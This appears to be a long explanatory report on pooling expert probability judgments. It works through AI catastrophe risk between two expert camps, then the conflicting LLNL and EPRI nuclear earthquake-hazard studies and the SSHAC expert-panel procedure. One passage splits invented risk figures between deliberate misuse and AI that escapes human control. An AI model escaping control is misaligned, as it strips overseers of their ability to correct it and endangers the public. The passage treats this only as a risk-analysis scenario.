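Some analysts would rather not supply a weight. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) examine the view that probability is all a risk assessment needs, and mention interval probabilities among the alternatives. They also want a framework that reflects the practical separation between analyst and decision-maker. This is a fair argument for reporting the results separately, because an analyst who puts 50% on each branch has made part of the decision for someone else. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, raise a related question about individual experts. The usual methods assume that subjective probabilities can capture what a climate scientist knows, but her knowledge may not support that much precision.

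Imprecise probability represents a belief with a set of probabilities instead of one. The lowest is the lower probability and the highest the upper probability, so the two camps would give 0.12% and 20%. One way to interpret these is through bets. Someone with this belief would pay up to 0.12 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket for 20 cents or more. At prices in between, she would do neither. (Collecting on a bet about extinction is another problem.)

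An interval is an honest way to avoid choosing a weight, but it doesn't show how expert opinion is distributed within it. Two camps at the ends would produce the same interval as experts spread evenly between them. Intervals can also show disagreement where there is none. The two camps that gave two steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 in opposite orders agreed on a total of 6%, but multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives a range from 1% to 36%. A modeler should therefore calculate each branch first and form the interval from those results.

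If the threshold for acting is 2%, the government can't decide whether to act from an interval of 0.12% to 20% alone. It needs a rule for making decisions without a single probability.

The most cautious of the common rules is maxmin, which means choosing the action whose worst expected outcome is least bad. The expected losses in the example, including the cost of the measure, are:

| | Concerned branch | Skeptical branch |
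|---|---|---|
| No measure | 20% | 0.12% |
| Measure | 16.4% | 0.50% |

Both actions have worse results in the concerned branch, so only that column counts. The government acts because 16.4% is better than 20%, and it would do so at any cost up to 4% of the loss. The decision would be the same even if the skeptics outnumbered the concerned camp by a thousand to one. If each participant had a branch, the most worried participant's estimate of 55% would raise the acceptable cost to 11% of the loss.

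Maxmin sometimes favors inaction. Suppose someone adds a third branch in which slowing down careful developers lets reckless ones take the lead, so that the measure raises the risk from 15% to 25%. The worst result of acting is now 25.4%, including the cost of the measure, while the worst result of doing nothing is still 20%, so the government does nothing. The decision is very sensitive to which branches are in the model, and anyone can change it by adding a scenario that is alarming enough.

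Minimax regret looks less extreme. Regret is the difference between what an action achieves in a branch and what the best action there would have achieved. Doing nothing has a regret of 3.6% if the concerned camp is right, while acting has a regret of 0.376% if the skeptics are. The government acts because that has the smaller maximum regret. Although this rule has no explicit weights, in a yes-or-no choice with two branches it always gives the same answer as expected value with equal weights. Here, under either rule, the government would adopt the measure if it costs up to 2.012% of the loss.

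Smooth ambiguity aversion lies between expected value and maxmin. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities over and above a dislike of bad outcomes. In a standard thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. To express such a preference, the decision-maker keeps the weights but gives extra importance to branches with large expected losses. One simple version is to choose the action with the lowest value of

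w × (loss in concerned branch)^k + (1 − w) × (loss in skeptical branch)^k

With k = 1, this is ordinary expected value. Larger values of k express more aversion, and the rule approaches maxmin as k grows. In the example, the break-even weight on the concerned branch falls quickly:

| k | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.18% |

A government with k = 2 would act on even a one in 500 chance that the concerned camp is right. Whether this is reasonable is disputed. If the weights express everything the government believes, then the overall probability of catastrophe already includes its uncertainty about the camps, and penalizing that uncertainty counts it twice. The best defense of the penalty is that the weights are themselves guesses. But there is no obvious way to find the right k, and in this example k matters about as much as the weight did.

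Robust decision making instead starts with a plan and searches for the conditions under which the plan would do badly. The analyst runs each candidate measure through many combinations of assumptions, looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan to guard against them, and tries again. Robert Lempert, a co-author of the CCSP report, has long worked on this method, and in 1996 he, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes published a study of adaptive strategies for climate policy.

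In the AI example, the measure is worth buying only if the risk is above 2%. Buying it unnecessarily wastes at most 0.4% of the loss, while going without it costs 3.6% if the concerned camp is right. An analyst could then look for a cheaper measure. Any measure that removes a fifth of the risk for less than 0.024% of the loss, or $240 billion, is worth buying in both branches, whatever their weights. Since $240 billion is a lot of money to spend on AI safety, the camps have more room to agree than the gap between them suggests.

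An adaptive plan would prepare the expensive measure now and adopt it only if warning signs appear. This suits camps that disagree about the future but could agree on the signs. The 2023 study gives some reason for doubt, because the best warning sign found would be expected to close only about 5% of the camps' disagreement. A warning could also come too late. The analyst still decides which assumptions to test and how bad a result counts as a failure, so the plan depends on her judgment through these choices instead of through a weight.

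### Different risks, same ranking

Camps that disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to do about it. In September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argued for using several models, partly because governments ask different questions. A model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk limit should be clearest near that limit, while a model for choosing between safety measures should get the causes right. Models can also differ widely in their estimates of annual damage and still rank three measures in the same order. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

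The camps' two invented diagrams, each with four steps at even chances, give an extreme example. If a measure halves the chance of failure at one step, the skeptics' risk falls from 6.25% to 3.125%, and the concerned camp's falls from 93.75% to 90.625%. Both fall by 3.125 percentage points, so the camps would value the measure equally. The exact match depends on the even chances, but the example shows that a higher estimate of the risk doesn't always make reducing it more valuable.

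The camps' rankings can also differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the concerned camp divides its 20% into 18% from AI that escapes human control and 2% from deliberate misuse, while the skeptics divide their 0.12% into 0.02% from escape and 0.10% from misuse. If halving either risk cost the same, the concerned camp would choose to halve the risk of escape and the skeptics the risk of misuse. Even camps that agree on a ranking can disagree about how much to spend. Both might prefer A to B and B to C, while one wants to buy all three and the other none.

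People can also support the same action only because they hold incompatible beliefs, which economists call spurious unanimity. Suppose the two camps are considering a large program of AI testing. The concerned camp is 80% sure that the tests will reveal dangers and lead to a pause, while the skeptics are 80% sure that the tests will find nothing and allow rapid deployment. Each camp values the result it wants at +10 and the opposite result at −15. Both then expect a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so both support the program.

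If both camps thought a pause and rapid deployment were equally likely, each would expect a loss of 2.5 and vote against the program. The concerned camp gains only if the chance of a pause is above 60%, and the skeptics gain only if it is below 40%. No single probability justifies support from both camps, so they agree on the program only because they disagree about how likely a pause is.

This problem doesn't arise in the same form when the camps judge loss by the same standard. A measure that is worth its cost in both branches is then also worth its cost under every weighted average of their results. But the camps' reasons still matter. Two camps that reach 6% while disagreeing about both steps would each approve the measure with the 2% threshold. If the lower estimate is right at each step, however, the true risk is 1% and the measure isn't worth buying. A modeler should check which steps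 produced the agreement before treating it as reassurance.

### Risk limits and the law

A regulator may check risk against a fixed limit instead of weighing costs and benefits. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) outline a system in which AI developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. If the limit for catastrophe were 1%, the skeptics' result would be well below it and the concerned camp's would be twenty times the limit. The combined risk would reach the limit when the weight on the concerned branch reached 4.4%.

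At a weight of 10%, the combined risk is 2.1%, and the developer would have to cut it by about half. If the regulator instead required every branch to pass, the concerned camp's estimate would have to fall by 95%. If she compared the limit with the median of the weighted branches, the developer would pass without doing anything, because the skeptical branch has most of the weight. Nuclear regulators have faced a similar choice between the mean and the median.

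Abrahamsson (2002) saw the same difficulty in Swedish decisions about land use and hazardous plants. In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, he wrote that without an account of the uncertainties, comparing a result with a risk limit becomes "a fairly arbitrary exercise". Most AI risk models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing safety measures, but Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds.

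The law already asks for estimates of this general kind. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced systems, using "state of the art" methods. In California, SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, which include risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish information about how they do so. Harm on that scale is far smaller than the end of civilization, and camps that disagree widely about the risk of extinction may disagree much less about the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

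According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code doesn't define "state of the art", and frameworks like it largely leave the details of the method open. A developer whose experts had split into camps could apparently submit a pooled number, both results, or only the one showing lower risk.

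## How did two nuclear studies of the same earthquakes reach different answers?

In 1989, two groups published estimates of earthquake hazard for many of the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their medians were close, but at several sites their means differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Whether a plant met a safety limit could therefore depend on which study a regulator used and whether she looked at the mean or the median.

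### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Bernreuter and Minichino's *Seismic Hazard Analysis* describes four steps. The analyst maps the seismic sources, the faults or zones where earthquakes start. She estimates how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. She chooses an attenuation model, which predicts how shaking weakens with distance. Finally, she combines the three.

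For the second step, analysts commonly use the Gutenberg-Richter relation:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a reflects how active the source is, and b describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. If the only source near a site has an a of 3 and a b of 0.9, it produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more about every 32 years, 6 or more about every 250 years, and 7 or more about every 2,000 years.

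The attenuation model gives the chance that an earthquake of each size will shake the site harder than, say, 0.2g, or a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. This is a probability because two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake the ground differently. With invented chances, the calculation is:

| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Chance of exceeding 0.2g at the site | Exceedances per year |
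|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.0276 | 0.5% | 0.00014 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.0035 | 5% | 0.00017 |
| 7 or more | 0.0005 | 30% | 0.00015 |

The total is 0.00046 a year, or about once every 2,200 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives a hazard curve, a graph of how often the shaking exceeds each level.

Each set of assumptions gives one curve, so experts who draw different zones or prefer different attenuation models produce a family of curves. The spread between the curves represents epistemic uncertainty. At any level of shaking, the analyst can report the mean of the curves, which is a linear pool, or a fractile, which is the value below which a given share of the curves lies. The median is the 50% fractile.

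### Short records and old faults

A third of the hazard in the table comes from earthquakes that happen once in 2,000 years. The historical record that the eastern experts used covered about 300 years, and the instrumental record only 30 to 40. With the invented rates, a 300-year record would have a 14% chance of including even one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more.

In coastal California, analysts can often match earthquakes to known faults. This is much harder east of the Rocky Mountains, according to *Identification and Characterization of Seismic Sources* (1995), a draft guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Forces that no longer exist created most of the geological structures there, and those structures have little or no connection with the forces acting today, so it is unclear where the next large earthquake might start. An earthquake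 struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and in 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested that the NRC assess how likely large earthquakes were along the whole eastern seaboard.

### Eleven individuals and six teams

The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) to estimate the earthquake hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rockies. It also recommended that the industry do an independent study, so a consortium of utilities funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of the sites. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how differently the two studies used their experts.

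LLNL sent questionnaires to individuals. Eleven seismicity experts each drew a map of source zones and estimated how active each zone was, and five ground-motion experts each supplied several attenuation models. EPRI instead asked six teams of geoscientists about the sources. It held a workshop on attenuation and then selected three models.

LLNL ran the calculation for each of the 55 possible pairs of a seismicity expert and a ground-motion expert, then combined the results. In an earlier LLNL study of nine old plants, Bernreuter and Minichino had defended combining results last because the model is non-linear. Non-linearity is also a reason to keep each AI camp's views together through the whole calculation. But pairing every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert keeps an expert's views together only within each half of the calculation. This is reasonable if opinions about where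 earthquakes start have little to do with opinions about how shaking fades.

The weights were harder to defend. In a ten-site study that LLNL prepared for the NRC in the mid-1980s, they depended on how the experts rated themselves. One expert gave a self-rating of 7 for one region of the country and 10 for another. LLNL itself said that the choice of weights needed more research, and Cooke's calibration tests later showed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

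The ten-site study preserved the diversity of opinion in its final results, as intended. For weak shaking, the 85% fractile of the yearly frequency was about 40 times the 15% fractile, and for strong shaking it was more than 100 times.

### Similar medians, different means

The two studies generally agreed on median hazard, but their means at several sites differed by two orders of magnitude or more (Hanks, *Imperfect science*, 1997). The Department of Energy (DOE), which had its own nuclear sites to protect, needed to know why. It published its findings in *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), also known as DOE-STD-1024-92.

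The two studies differed mainly in how their experts had assessed their uncertainty, although some of the experts were the same. DOE reports that the studies' computer programs gave similar results when analysts fed them the same inputs, so the programs were not the cause. Budnitz and colleagues later concluded more generally that differences between such studies came from procedure, not technical matters.

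Risk Engineering, a consulting firm, found that individual LLNL experts had given much wider ranges than the EPRI teams. In the most extreme case that DOE describes, one expert's range for earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston ran from one every 20 days to one every 2,290 years. One every 20 days is about 18 a year. Even with a weight of only 1%, that rate adds one earthquake every five and a half years to the mean rate, but it barely changes the median.

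Wide ranges raise the mean even without such strange answers. LLNL found that its estimates of yearly frequency were roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The spread between the 15% and 85% fractiles determines σ, so it also determines where the mean falls:

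| 85% fractile divided by 15% fractile | Mean divided by median | Share of the distribution below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 71% |
| 40 | 4.9 | 81% |
| 100 | 11.8 | 87% |

If two studies had the same median, but one had a tenfold spread and the other a hundredfold spread, their means would differ by more than a factor of six. This also helps explain two 1991 findings by DOE's working group. The LLNL mean was sensitive to the upper tail of the distribution, and it generally lay above the 85% fractile at the sites LLNL had evaluated.

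The clearest figures come from the Savannah River Site, a DOE nuclear complex in South Carolina, for which LLNL had 2,750 hazard curves. According to DOE, the highest curve contributed 13% of the mean hazard, and the highest 21 contributed about half. Those 21 curves were therefore about 130 times as high, on average, as the rest. The highest curve gave a 1 in 7.6 chance per year of shaking above 0.25g, which DOE considered extremely high given the region's history. If the 13% applies at that level of shaking, the mean was about 1 in 2,700 per year, and removing the 21 curves would reduce it to 1 in 5,400.

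The mean can still be a valid summary if the weight given to the highest curves is justified. The working group had serious doubts about those curves, but acknowledged that its judgment was controversial.

EPRI's lower mean was not clearly better. It could have been too low for the same kind of reason that LLNL's could have been too high. EPRI used only three attenuation models, so it may have underestimated how uncertain the shaking was. In some cases, it also assumed that the zone containing the site would have no earthquakes above magnitude 5.

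### Expert 5

The most disputed LLNL inputs came from one of the five ground-motion experts, whom DOE calls LLNL-AE5. He started from earthquake intensity, a scale based on what people feel and the damage they see. To estimate acceleration, he combined the relationship between intensity and acceleration in California with data on how intensity declines with distance in the East.

Risk Engineering objected that a given intensity might correspond to different accelerations in the two regions, because the shaking differs in frequency, duration and type of wave. It also said that substituting one relationship into the other biased the results. Expert 5's model fitted eastern recordings poorly, particularly at low frequencies, but none of his colleagues' models matched the recordings of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake at all distances from 40 to 200 kilometers.

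If the five experts count equally, each supplies a fifth of the curves. If all of expert 5's curves are higher than everyone else's, they make up every fractile above 80% and can dominate the mean, while the overall median is only the 62.5% fractile of the other four experts' curves. LLNL had recognized by 1987 that his input could dominate the upper fractiles, especially at rock sites. It thought the mean was a relatively poor choice for comparing sites because it was so sensitive to outliers.

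Expert 5's model accounts for only part of the difference between the two studies. It mattered less at Savannah River, which is on deep soil, and some of the site's highest curves may have come from the way LLNL converted a seismicity expert's intensity-based rates into magnitudes.

Risk Engineering recommended deleting expert 5's model. It also recommended leaving out one of EPRI's six teams at Savannah River, for the opposite fault. That team had given the zone containing the site a low probability of being active, so its estimates didn't fully account for past earthquakes nearby.

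DOE's standard plots the mean hazard at Savannah River with and without expert 5, next to draft results from a new LLNL study. In the draft results, the mean had fallen about eightfold at 0.20g. The working group thought that a correction calculated without expert 5 came closer to the new results, and DOE adopted the LLNL results that excluded him. Dropping an expert gives him a weight of zero, which is a strong step to take on evidence from one site, especially one where his model had little influence. His model's poor fit to eastern recordings was a better reason to drop him. By then, he had also revised the model himself.

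### DOE's recipe

DOE still had two studies to combine. For sites with results from both, the procedure that DOE recommends has three main steps:

1. Take the median hazard curve from each study, leaving expert 5 out of LLNL's.
2. Find the acceleration on each curve at the target yearly probability, such as one in 1,000, and take the geometric mean of the two accelerations.
3. Multiply the result by 1.80, or by 1.65 for the rarest target, one in 5,000.

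If LLNL's median curve gives 0.12g and EPRI's gives 0.10g at one in 1,000, the geometric mean is about 0.11g and the design value is 0.20g.

This is geometric pooling with equal weight on each study, although it pools accelerations instead of probabilities. The choice of average mattered little because the medians were close, typically differing by a factor of 1.2 according to DOE. If that factor refers to acceleration, as the recipe suggests, the yearly frequencies probably differed by less than a factor of two, because in LLNL's ten-site study a fourfold range in acceleration corresponded to a 40- to 100-fold range in frequency.

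The multiplier in the third step matters much more because it nearly doubles the answer. DOE started from the medians to get a stable estimate, but medians alone would have ignored how uncertain the hazard was. DOE added the multiplier to account for that uncertainty, calculating it from the 15% to 85% fractiles at eastern nuclear plants. The most extreme curves no longer affected the result, but everyone relied on a single multiplier. DOE expected the multiplier to be cautious and called the method a reasonable interim solution. It canceled the standard in 2001.

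For probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often accidents will happen, DOE instead advised analysts to run the LLNL and EPRI curves separately and see which accident sequences mattered most under each. It warned them not to rely on the absolute risk numbers. This amounts to reporting both results, and it suits analysts looking for a plant's weak points.

The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, NUREG-1150, asked panels of experts for probability distributions on disputed questions and averaged them with equal weights (linear pooling). But for earthquakes, which it analyzed at two of the plants, it used the LLNL and EPRI hazard curves separately and reported both sets of results.

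### Asking the experts again

LLNL itself responded by going back to its experts. In the 1980s, it had asked them for a and b in the Gutenberg-Richter relation, with a range for each. Sobel explains that this led to very large uncertainties at high magnitudes. Suppose an expert's best guesses are 3 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, but a could be 0.3 higher or lower and b could be 0.1 higher or lower. At magnitude 4, the highest rate is 25 times the lowest. At magnitude 7, the highest rate is 100 times the lowest, from one earthquake every 200 years to one every 20,000, because the uncertainty in b is multiplied by the magnitude. An expert could easily give modest-looking ranges for a and b without realizing how widely the resulting earthquake rates would vary.

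In 1992, LLNL interviewed the experts individually and asked them directly how often earthquakes of two sizes would happen. One was magnitude 3.75, and the other was three quarters of the way from 3.75 to the largest magnitude the expert thought possible. The experts could compare their answers with curves from the historical record and with the rates their old values of a and b implied.

The seismicity experts' uncertainties shrank significantly at all magnitudes, but their preferred values hardly changed. At 0.2g, the new seismicity inputs alone cut the mean hazard about fivefold. The ground-motion experts also gave new estimates, which reduced it by a further factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Altogether, the mean fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The medians also fell, and the LLNL results moved closer to EPRI's, although sizable differences remained at sites with few earthquakes and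 at sites on soil.

Much of the gap between the two means therefore came from how LLNL asked its questions. The interviewers had told the experts that the earlier method had a problem, so some may have narrowed their ranges because they thought LLNL wanted them to. But the experts could check their new answers against recorded earthquakes, so the change is more likely to have been a real improvement.

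This time LLNL pooled the ground-motion estimates before running the model. Tests showed that the hazard was the same as when it used each expert's model separately. The mean should be the same, because LLNL had already paired every ground-motion expert with every seismicity expert, so averaging the ground-motion estimates first doesn't change it. This result doesn't carry over to AI camps that each supply a whole chain of steps, where the order of averaging changed the answer from 10.9% to 4.3%.

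### Regulating by the median

The NRC based its rule for new plants on medians rather than the unstable means. For each of 29 eastern plants of fairly recent design, it used LLNL's revised results to calculate the median yearly probability that shaking would exceed the plant's Safe Shutdown Earthquake, the shaking that essential equipment must withstand. The middle value among the 29 plants was one in 100,000. The design for a new plant would start from the level of shaking that had this same median probability of being exceeded at its site.

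The draft guide set this out in 1995, and NRC's *Issue 199* confirms that the final version, Regulatory Guide 1.165, used a median annual value of one in 100,000. Like the draft, the marked-up text of the final guide that Meyer (1996) circulated in *Office Concurrence on Final Rule* accepted both the LLNL and EPRI studies, so an applicant could use either.

When new plants are compared with old ones, a study can overestimate the median hazard everywhere by the same factor without changing a new plant's design, because the benchmark is too high by that factor too. This works only if the benchmark and the new site's hazard come from the same study. An earlier NRC proposal therefore included a separate target for each study, for example one in 10,000 for LLNL and three in 100,000 for EPRI. The 1995 draft used LLNL's benchmark for both, so an applicant could end up with a weaker design by choosing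 EPRI at a site where EPRI's median was lower.

The Association of Engineering Geologists opposed the whole approach. Keaton (1993), in *Comments by the Association of Engineering Geologists*, objected that a median gives every expert equal weight, so cautious and less cautious opinions offset each other. The association asked why the least cautious expert should count as much as the most cautious one when public safety was at stake. It also feared that both sides in licensing disputes would hire experts to shift the result. It wanted engineers to design for the largest credible earthquake, whatever its probability.

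The objection about weights applies just as much to an equal-weight mean, but the mean is more sensitive to the highest curves. At Savannah River, doubling the 21 highest curves would have raised the mean by half without changing the median. The median's insensitivity is an advantage if those curves come from badly worded questions, but a serious flaw if they come from the experts who are right.

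The medians also shifted as the science changed. By 2004, preliminary US Geological Survey work suggested that the benchmark for the same 29 sites had risen to six or seven in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models.

The dispute between LLNL and EPRI also led the NRC, DOE and EPRI to sponsor SSHAC. According to the National Academies, which reviewed SSHAC's work, the committee's original task was mainly to reconcile the two studies.

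## What did the SSHAC procedure put in place of averaging opinions?

Budnitz and the other six members of SSHAC began work in early 1993. They chose to work out how to run the next earthquake hazard study rather than decide whether LLNL or EPRI had the better estimate. They reviewed many past studies, including those two, and found several faults in how analysts had used their experts.

Some studies had spread responsibility so widely among experts, analysts and sponsors that nobody was clearly accountable for the combined result. Experts had too little time to argue face to face, so misunderstandings could go uncorrected and look like disagreements. Analysts often chose a formula for combining opinions, usually equal weights, before they knew what the opinions were. Experts also didn't always see what their answers implied before the analysts used them, as with LLNL's questions about a and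 b. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a journal summary of the same work, also describes confusion about roles. One expert might be defending a theory, judging other people's theories and speaking for the whole field at the same time. Some experts complained that the way analysts combined their answers was a "black box".

SSHAC also thought that earlier studies had the wrong goal. An average of five experts' opinions describes those five people, but a government deciding where to build a reactor wants to know what the whole field would conclude. SSHAC therefore treated a panel as a sample of the field. It aimed for a "community distribution" showing the center, body and range of the views that the field's experts would hold if they had all seen the same data and heard the same arguments.

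### Four kinds of agreement

Budnitz and colleagues distinguished four things that people might mean by consensus. The examples here are invented:

| Type | What every expert accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same model or value | "This attenuation model is right." |
| 2 | The same probability distribution | "This model deserves 60% and that one 40%." |
| 3 | One distribution as a fair picture of the panel | "We disagree, and this shows by how much." |
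| 4 | One distribution as a fair picture of the informed community | "The field would disagree, and this shows by how much." |

SSHAC sought only Type 4 and treated Type 3 as a useful step toward it. Agreement about the science is almost impossible when the evidence is thin, and pressing for it can let the strongest personality win or lead the group to play down its differences and report too little uncertainty. An expert can accept a Type 4 distribution without giving up her own view. SSHAC advised panel leaders to say early that nobody is choosing a winning model, so that continued disagreement doesn't feel like failure.

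The committee tried this in workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one. But when the organizers asked them to assign weights to the whole range of models, their weights were "remarkably similar". This could happen if, for example, one expert gave two models weights of 55% and 45% and another gave them 45% and 55%. The two experts would choose different models, but their weights for each model would differ by only ten percentage points.

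The similar weights are encouraging, but they come from the committee's trial of its own method, with experts who had just heard the same presentations. They suggest that the experts read the state of their field in much the same way, though all of them could still have been wrong about how the ground shakes.

### Proponents, evaluators and owners

Budnitz and colleagues dealt with the confusion about roles by naming them. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator questions the proponents, examines the data and decides how credible each model is. A resource expert supplies specialized knowledge, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near a site. An integrator builds the distribution that represents the informed community. One person can play several of these roles during a study, but should always know which one.

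In the largest studies, panel members answer twice. They first act as evaluators and give their own estimates and uncertainties. They then act as integrators and estimate what the informed community's average and spread would be. An expert can therefore defend her own estimate while acknowledging that most of her colleagues would give a higher one.

SSHAC also insisted that the integrator in charge of a study take intellectual responsibility for the result, even though the sponsor owns it. The integrator therefore cannot simply collect experts' numbers and feed them into a program. In a study with a panel, the integrator also leads the discussions, and SSHAC expected this job to need a team of two or three people who together understood earthquakes, hazard calculations and how to question experts. The team should represent what the panel has learned, not act as a "super-expert" with the last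 word on which model is best.

The procedure depends on finding evaluators who can step back from their own theories. Budnitz and colleagues pointed to the rules for a seismic study at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, as an example to follow. Candidates had to be willing to give up the role of proponent, and the project could consider removing anyone who supported only one model. Such rules make it easier to agree on weights, partly because they keep the most committed dissenters off the panel. Dissenters can still appear before the panel as proponents, but the evaluators decide how much weight their models get.

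### Four levels of study

A full panel is expensive. SSHAC had in mind sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more, and it thought that most questions in a hazard study didn't need one. It defined four levels:

| Level | Who evaluates the models | How they learn about rival views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator | Reads the literature and draws on experience |
| 2 | The integrator | Also contacts proponents and resource experts |
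| 3 | The integrator | Also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by the integrator | The panel questions proponents and debates the models |

Budnitz and colleagues illustrate the first three levels with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. At Level 1, the integrator reads earlier hazard studies and recent research on the region's earthquakes. At Level 2, she might also talk to a geologist who believes that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years. She would ask how he dated them, how he knows they were large and what others think of his evidence. If federal money for strengthening the bridge depended on this question, she could study it at Level 3 by inviting the geologist and his critics to a workshop, and keep everything else at Level 1.

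The goal is the same at every level, but the higher levels give more confidence that the integrator hasn't missed a serious view. SSHAC wanted independent peer reviewers at every level. It generally preferred reviewers who follow a study from the start because they can correct mistakes before the work is finished, although this involvement may make them less objective.

### When equal weights are fair

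SSHAC liked equal weights because they spare the integrator from ranking her colleagues and defending the ranking to a regulator. But it thought equal weights were justified only if the experts were equally credible, were either independent of one another or equally dependent on one another, and together formed an unbiased sample of the informed community.

Specialists who read the same papers are never fully independent. Budnitz and colleagues therefore recommended giving all the evaluators the same data, models and arguments, so that their knowledge would overlap as much as possible. This makes their errors less independent, but SSHAC wasn't relying on errors to cancel out. It wanted several well-informed accounts of the same field, and if they are equally well informed, there is little reason to favor one over another.

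For the same reason, SSHAC put equal weights on evaluators and "not on models". Discussion can make evaluators equally well informed, but some models will still be less credible than others. Equal weights on models would also favor any approach with several published versions, whereas an evaluator can notice that the versions overlap and divide one model's weight among them.

The sampling condition fails if one evaluator behaves like a proponent. Suppose one member of a panel of five will consider only a single model. SSHAC imagined adding four people who resemble the other four members. The member who considers only one model would then be one of nine, so the weight on that position would fall from 20% to 11%, while each of the other four positions would have two supporters and a weight of 22%.

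The integrator can use unequal weights in such cases, after giving the expert every chance to argue that the position is representative. SSHAC thought it was less threatening to ask whether a position was representative than whether it was correct. It also allowed "weighing" in place of "weighting". Suppose two experts give different probability curves for the same quantity because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other finds it irrelevant. After studying their reasons, the integrator might conclude that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values of the quantity but can't be dismissed at moderate ones. She can then draw a curve that follows the second expert at very low values and gives the first more influence at moderate ones. She shows it to both experts, adjusts it if they have good objections, and publishes it with her reasons and their original curves. SSHAC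 preferred explicit weights where feasible, partly because having to state them discourages people from taking extreme positions they can't defend.

### One expert in five, or one in a hundred

Outliers were the hardest cases. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose view is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. They describe an expert in a past study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would strike throughout the northeastern United States.

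On a panel of five, equal weights give the outlier 20%. An integrator who wants to represent the panel has no basis for a lower weight except her own scientific opinion, because the outlier is a fifth of the panel. If she wants to represent the wider community of specialists, she can ask the panel how many other specialists share the outlier's view. Even the outlier may agree that about one in a hundred do. The outlier's weight then becomes 1%, and the other four experts share the remaining 99%.

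To see how much this matters, suppose the outlier puts the yearly frequency of some damaging level of shaking at 1 in 100, and the other four put it at 1 in 10,000 (these figures are invented):

| Weight on the outlier | Mean yearly frequency | Outlier's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 96% |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |

With equal weights, the mean is about 20 times what four of the five experts believe. Lowering the outlier's weight to 1% removes most of its effect, but the mean is still double what the other four believe.

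The 1% is still a headcount, so it is open to Keith's objection that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. It is also only the panel's guess at what a hundred colleagues would say. The second half of the definition offers some protection, because a lone specialist with good evidence isn't an outlier if her colleagues recognize the evidence as good.

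In practice, the rule mostly affects experts who think the hazard is high, because SSHAC saw no point in reducing a weight if doing so would hardly change the answer. If the fifth expert had said 1 in a million, equal weights would have lowered the mean by only about 20%, and the integrator could have kept the weights equal.

### From weights to a hazard estimate

The weights enter the hazard calculation through a logic tree. Each fork is a question that the evidence hasn't settled, and each branch is a possible answer with its weight. In an invented example, the first fork is about where damaging earthquakes can start. Their rate near the site is 0.002 a year in a "known faults" model and 0.01 a year in a "whole region" model. The second fork is about ground motion. Each of these earthquakes has a 5% chance of producing shaking above 0.2g at the site under a "weak shaking" model, and a 20%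 chance under a "strong shaking" model.

Suppose five evaluators put 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% on strong shaking. With equal weights on the evaluators, that branch gets 40% and weak shaking gets 60%. Suppose that the same procedure gives 70% to known faults and 30% to the whole region. Multiplying the weights along each path, and the earthquake rate by the chance of strong enough shaking, gives four results:

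| Source model | Ground-motion model | Weight | Yearly frequency of exceeding 0.2g | Weight × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Weak shaking | 42% | 0.0001 | 0.000042 |
| Known faults | Strong shaking | 28% | 0.0004 | 0.000112 |
| Whole region | Weak shaking | 18% | 0.0005 | 0.000090 |
| Whole region | Strong shaking | 12% | 0.0020 | 0.000240 |

The last column adds up to the mean, 0.00048, or about once in 2,100 years. Half of that mean comes from the last path, which has only 12% of the weight.

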